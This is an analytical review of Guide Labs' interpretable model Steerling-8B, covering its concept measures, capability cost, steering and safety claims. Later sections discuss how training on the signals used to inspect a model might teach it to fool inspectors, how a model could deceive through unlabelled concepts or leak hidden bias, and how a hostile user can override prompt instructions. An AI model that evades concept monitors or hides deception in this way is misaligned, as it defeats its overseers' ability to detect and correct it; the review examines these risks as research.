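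The concept loss of 0.002 at the end of each stage is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because almost none of the 33,732 labels apply to any one passage. If ten did, a model that ignored the text and gave every label the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.003. The company also reports an area under the ROC curve of 0.962 for detecting known concepts, which is more informative because guessing would score 0.5.

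To measure label alignment, Mistral compared the names of a random sample of concepts with the tokens that each concept's direction promotes most. A score of 3 means many of the tokens are off-topic, and a 4 means only a few are. Pretraining never rewarded this match directly, so 3.73 is a good sign. However, Mistral also wrote the names, and many individual labels could be poor even with an average of 3.77.

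The rise in overlap after instruction tuning is the worst of these results, because it affects the version people would use to ask questions. When known and discovered concepts carry the same information, dividing credit between them is partly arbitrary. "Consumer debt" might get 2.0, or only 1.0 while a discovered concept gets the other 1.0. Madsen and colleagues suggest that overlap rises because concepts in answers differ more from those in the surrounding text than they did in pretraining, which makes them harder to predict. Some of the rise may also be an artefact, since the measure goes up when the contributions grow, even if they are no more correlated.

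### Whether interpretability improves with scale

Madsen and colleagues claim that models built this way become easier to understand as they grow. To test this, they trained next-token and diffusion models with backbones of about 10 million to 5 billion parameters, with and without the concept module. In the models with the module, concept share, label alignment, concept detection and overlap all improved with more computing power. Label alignment improved mainly with more data, and overlap mainly with larger models.

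They then fitted curves to the small diffusion models' results and used them to predict Steerling-8B's. Its concept share (0.876) and label alignment (3.77) were slightly below the predictions of 0.915 and 3.87. Overlap was 1.55 against a predicted 2.16, which they present as better than expected. But they also fitted a second curve, which treats model size and amount of data separately and matches the small models more closely. It predicted an overlap of 0.62, much better than Steerling-8B's actual 1.55.

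The curves are also fitted to a narrow range of compute. The largest compute budget for the small models with a concept module was about 31 times the smallest, well short of the three orders of magnitude given in the report's abstract. Steerling-8B used about 250 times more compute than the largest of these budgets. The fit therefore gives little information about where the trends level off. For overlap in diffusion models, the 90% interval for the eventual level runs from 0 to 3.7, which includes values far worse than today's.

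The choice of measure also matters. In 2025, Ismail and colleagues used a different measure of concept detection and found that it stayed flat across three model sizes. The small runs do improve on all four newer measures, but instruction tuning then nearly doubled Steerling-8B's overlap without changing its size.

### The cost in capability

Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with open models of similar size. The scores below are averages over seven benchmarks for the base models and six for the instruction-tuned ones.

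| Model | Training compute | Base model | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

The base version of Steerling-8B scores about 11% below the average of the other six models. After instruction tuning, the gap to the other five is about 26%, and Steerling-8B beats only LLaMA2.

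Interpretability accounts for only part of this gap. Every other model had at least twice the compute, and Steerling-8B's training had two problems. Pretraining gradually raised the typical share of masked tokens from 20% to 80%, which left the model little context, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. The training data also contained little mathematics and code. Mid-training corrected both, raising MMLU by 17 points and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 14.0 to 44.4.

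LLaDA is the closest comparison because it is also a diffusion model and used only about twice the compute. The two base models score about the same on HellaSwag (70.5 for LLaDA, 70.3 for Steerling-8B), but LLaDA does far better on GSM8K, where it scores 70.3. LLaDA's results suggest that diffusion training is not limiting Steerling-8B's performance, though the two models also differ in their data.

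Measuring how much the concept module reduces performance requires comparing models that differ only in whether they include it. Ismail and colleagues did this at three model sizes and found almost the same average accuracy with and without the module. The later scaling runs also include such pairs, from which Madsen and colleagues conclude that the performance loss is "a fixed offset, not a growing tax".

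The offset between their fitted curves is not quite fixed. In the diffusion models, loss scales as compute to the power −0.053 without the module and −0.072 with it, so the gap narrows as compute grows. If that continued, the interpretable models would eventually overtake the others. More modestly, Madsen and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the concept library, which is the same size in every model and so makes up about 89% of the smallest one, hurting its performance, but only 4% of Steerling-8B. This is plausible, but it makes the small models a poor guide to how much the module affects loss at eight billion parameters. The runs show no sign that the penalty grows with scale. Measuring it directly would require training a second Steerling-8B on the same data without the module.

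All of these models are far behind the frontier of 2026. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the instruction-tuned Steerling-8B scores 29.5% and the best of the others scores 36.4%, compared with 25% for guessing. By the end of 2025, leading models had passed 90% on the most carefully vetted subset of GPQA. In August 2026, Barbiero described Steerling-8B as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design, so we don't yet know how much this approach would lower a frontier model's performance.

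## The argument that built-in interpretability makes AI safer

Guide Labs makes three claims about safety, in separate texts:

- Users can check an output. In its seed announcement, Guide Labs promised models that "domain experts can reliably understand, trust, and debug".
- Developers can find the cause of a fault. On its website, Guide Labs claims that its models make it easier to identify what caused an error and to notice when a model relies on a spurious signal.
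- Developers can correct a fault without retraining the model. When it released Steerling-8B in February 2026, Guide Labs wrote that steering, which strengthens or suppresses a concept while the model generates text, could replace thousands of safety training examples.

Wang argued in 2018 that people trust and use models they understand. Adebayo gives a more urgent reason in the March 2026 version of his essay, writing that AI systems are becoming "more capable and opaque in equal measure" on the way to superintelligence. His example is DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo. The European champion Fan Hui found a serious weakness in the program before its match against Lee Sedol, yet it went on to play one of the most creative moves in the game's history. Adebayo concludes that superhuman ability can coexist with flaws nobody can see. But Fan Hui found the weakness by playing against the program,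 so the story supports testing as much as interpretability.

Adebayo also lists recent failures. Leading models complied with up to 100% of medically illogical requests and gave false information about drugs, and lawyers filed briefs citing court decisions that an AI assistant had invented. It isn't clear that Steerling-8B's explanations would have caught either problem. They would probably show the same concepts for a false statement about a drug as for a true one, namely the drug and its uses. The search for similar training text always returns the nearest passages, so a lawyer would get results even for an invented case and would have to notice that none of them was the cited case.

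The method is better suited to lending, an example from the company's 2024 launch text. Steerling-8B's library has about 38 labels for references to demographic groups, and a loan officer could check whether any of them are among the concepts behind a loan refusal.

### What Clarity's users can see and change

In June 2026, Guide Labs launched Clarity, a chatbot that runs on the instruction-tuned Steerling-8B, as an invitation-only research preview. Plant and Guo (2026), in *Introducing Clarity*, demonstrate it with a question about African wildlife. A panel lists the most common concepts in the conversation. Clicking part of the answer shows the concepts behind that part and the training passages most similar to it. At launch, Clarity did not yet show which words of the prompt had mattered.

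To change an answer, the user searches the library for a concept and amplifies or suppresses it. Amplifying "Marine Sea Life" made the wildlife answer focus more on fish, and another panel let the user compare the two versions. Plant and Guo acknowledge that rewording the prompt can often do the same. They see more value in suppression, because it can keep something out of an answer even when someone asks for it in the prompt.

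Their example of suppression is about hiring. When they asked the model to describe a computer scientist, it wrote about a man. After they suppressed the concept "Person-Role Nouns", the description was gender neutral, and they concluded that the chatbot could support hiring with more confidence. But they had only changed the wording of one description. Suppression works partly by lowering the scores of words that go with a concept, so one would expect neutral wording even if the model still associated the job with men. An employer needs to know whether the model rates equally good applications from men and women differently, which it could still do without mentioning gender.

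### Suppressing the concepts behind a harmful answer

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) describes how a developer can audit and fix a harmful answer. To audit it, the developer lists the concepts that contributed to it and retrieves similar training passages, each with a similarity score between 0 and 1. To fix it, the developer can suppress those concepts, or record the pattern of concepts behind a refusal, such as "I cannot help with that", and impose that pattern on the harmful request.

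The company tried this on prompts from WildGuard, a public safety dataset, covering weapons, chemical agents, self-harm and manipulation. The share of prompts that produced a harmful answer fell from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs does not report how many prompts it used or how it decided which answers were harmful. It also gives no figures for the effect on ordinary answers. This is the most serious omission, because a model that refused every request would also give no harmful answers.

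It is also unclear how much suppression achieves by itself. According to the main text, suppression and copied refusals together produced the 29%, while the chart's caption suggests that each method reached it. The difference matters because a developer can impose a copied refusal on any prompt without using the audit or knowing which concepts caused the harm. The worked examples of the fix all use copied refusals. This method also requires a way to select prompts, or the model would refuse harmless questions too.

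Guide Labs reports that its method did better than fine-tuning on 10,000 corrective examples. But the company fine-tuned a different model, LLaMA-8B, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. Fine-tuning Steerling-8B on the same examples would have been a fairer test. The demonstration also used a base version of Steerling-8B, with no instruction tuning, so it gives little evidence of how much steering would add to a chatbot that already refuses most harmful requests.

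The evidence for the audit is weaker than the evidence for the fix. It consists of selected answers shown beside training passages that resemble them, and Guide Labs concedes in its technical report that this resemblance does not show that the passages influenced the answers. A developer who deleted those passages and retrained the model might still get the same answers.

### How well steering works

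Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, calls the usual ways of controlling a model "blunt instruments". A hostile user can override a standing instruction in the prompt, and fine-tuning that removes one behaviour can damage others without anyone noticing. His example is a health assistant that must offer medical guidance while accounting for the legal consequences of its advice, which would require adjusting several concepts at once.

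To amplify a concept, the software scales the concept's direction to length 1 and adds it to the model's internal state wherever a token is still masked, in every layer $l$ from a chosen one onwards:

$$h^{(l)} \leftarrow h^{(l)} + \gamma\, e_c.$$

Here $e_c$ is the scaled direction and $\gamma$ is the strength. The software sets $\gamma$ separately for each concept so that the direction's largest possible boost to any token's logit is the same for every concept.

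Suppression pushes the internal state the other way and also lowers the logits of tokens that go with the concept. It subtracts only the concept's positive contributions, because subtracting the negative ones would raise the logits of other tokens. Suppose a publishing concept adds 2 to the logit of "publisher" and takes 1.5 from that of "breakpoints". Subtracting both contributions would lower "publisher" by 2 but raise "breakpoints" by 1.5, and the model might start writing about breakpoints. Madsen and colleagues ran into this problem with a real publishing concept.

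They also describe steering as a "closed-form edit" to a concept's term in the logit, which would make its immediate effect exactly predictable. This holds when a developer deletes the term just before the output. But amplification starts in earlier layers, and later layers can transform the added signal or leave it unused, so developers have to test how well it works.

Madsen and colleagues tested 72 randomly chosen concepts by having the model continue a fixed prompt for 128 tokens. Mistral, which had also named the concepts, gave each continuation two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either average is low. For comparison, they also tried putting the concept's name and description in the prompt.

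| Model and method | Concept | Fluency | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no intervention | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

After pretraining, steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the text was so much less fluent that prompting did better overall. About a third of the concepts, the rarer ones, never activated at any strength. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to the absence of injected concepts in training. So they added four short phases to mid-training in which they injected concepts and trained the model to activate them and to use words typical of them.

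The steering score then rose to 1.148, still just below the earlier score for prompting. Madsen and colleagues did not retest prompting on the mid-trained model, and it would probably have improved too. In a shorter trial, mid-training without the steering phases raised the steering score from 1.020 to 1.088, so general training helps. Adding the phases raised it to 1.189.

The overall score can also make a method look better than it is. If half the texts were on topic but garbled and the other half were fluent but off topic, both averages would be 1 and so would the overall score, even though every text had failed. When Madsen and colleagues scored each text separately and averaged the results, the mid-trained model got 0.963. They don't report this figure for prompting. An earlier test by Nguyen, with 100 concepts and 20 prompts for each, produced an overall score of 0.997 but didn't include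 a comparison with prompting.

The bigger gap for safety is that all these tests measure how well steering makes a model bring up a topic, but correcting a fault often means keeping something out. The only success rate for keeping something out is the one from March. The tests also don't cover the instruction-tuned model, whose final round of training left out the steering phases.

### Objections and replies

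In a post on the forum LessWrong about Guide Labs' release, a reader suggested that training on concept labels could make the model look interpretable while the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The reader called this "The Most Forbidden Technique", AI safety writers' name for training a model on the same signal used to inspect it, which may teach the model to fool the people inspecting it.

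The logit decomposition answers the point about causation well, since deleting a concept at the output does change the logit. The training is also less dangerous than its name suggests, because it rewards the model for matching labels on a text and doesn't penalize it for revealing unwelcome concepts. But the decomposition doesn't establish that a concept carries only what its label describes.

Researchers call it concept leakage when a concept carries information beyond its label. It can happen because a label is yes or no, while an activation can be any number between 0 and 1. A model could set "sports" to 0.80 in texts about men and 0.85 in texts about women, and later use the difference to predict words. A refusal could therefore still reflect gender bias even if no demographic concept contributed to it.

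Madsen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and train against it. During pretraining they replace the model's own activations with the correct labels, always at first and later about half the time, so that small differences like this one can't reach the output. When they phased out the replacement completely in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the match between concepts and their names stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when they kept it at about half.

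However, they phase it out during mid-training, because nobody supplies correct labels when the model is in use. From then on, leakage can again help the model. The loss that rewards correct labels still discourages it, but Madsen and colleagues report no direct test for leakage, such as trying to predict gender from the "sports" activation alone.

Even perfectly labelled concepts would explain only the last step of the computation. The decomposition doesn't cover Steerling-8B's 32 layers, which determine which concepts are active. A user might learn that "consumer debt" contributed to a refusal without learning why it was active. The earlier layers might have determined that the model would refuse, then activated the concept because it fits the wording of a refusal. Measuring the effect of each word in the prompt helps a little because it covers all the layers, but it doesn't show how they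 processed the word.

Madsen and colleagues reply that they offer a "targeted guarantee" about particular questions and do not claim that people can understand the whole model. This is reasonable but much more modest than the claim in Adebayo's essay, five months earlier, that the model was "fully transparent by design".

The choice of concepts is another weakness, probably the most important one for safety. Nearly all the labels name topics, and only eight concern alignment. The labels also record what is relevant to a passage, so an essay about deception should get a deception label, if one exists, but a convincing lie might not. Guide Labs released a second library in March 2026, but it covers content, tone, named entities and document types.

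The model could still have learned deception as one of its discovered concepts, but someone would have to recognise it among them. The discovered concepts Adebayo highlights are British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken text characters. Planning would be harder to find because a plan can extend over many sentences, while the decomposition explains one token at a time and then adds up the results for a passage.

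Madsen and colleagues propose growing libraries that users can extend, which would help if someone could supply reliable examples of deception. They also propose rewards defined over concepts, so that training could shape "which concepts it uses to decide". Such rewards would raise the LessWrong objection again in a stronger form. A model could earn a reward for keeping "deception" inactive either by being honest or by deceiving people through other concepts or the residual. In the second case, training would have disabled the signal meant to expose the deception.

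The published model can't show whether this would happen, because its training stops at supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, which could make it more likely to use whatever channels the labels miss. Madsen and colleagues suggest that a person could monitor an agent's concepts and correct them mid-task, but they haven't tested the method with reinforcement learning or on long agent tasks. No post listed on Guide Labs' *Our Blog* up to 29 October 2026 has either subject in its title.

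The success rates and steering scores all come from Guide Labs, which makes outside tests especially valuable. The company has published the model's weights and code, and Morishige describes running the model on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer from Nvidia, in *Can You See What's Inside?*. Outsiders could therefore repeat the steering tests and add the missing comparison with prompting. Checking the matches with training text would be harder because the public software does not directly support them, and Guide Labs asks anyone who wants that feature to get in touch.
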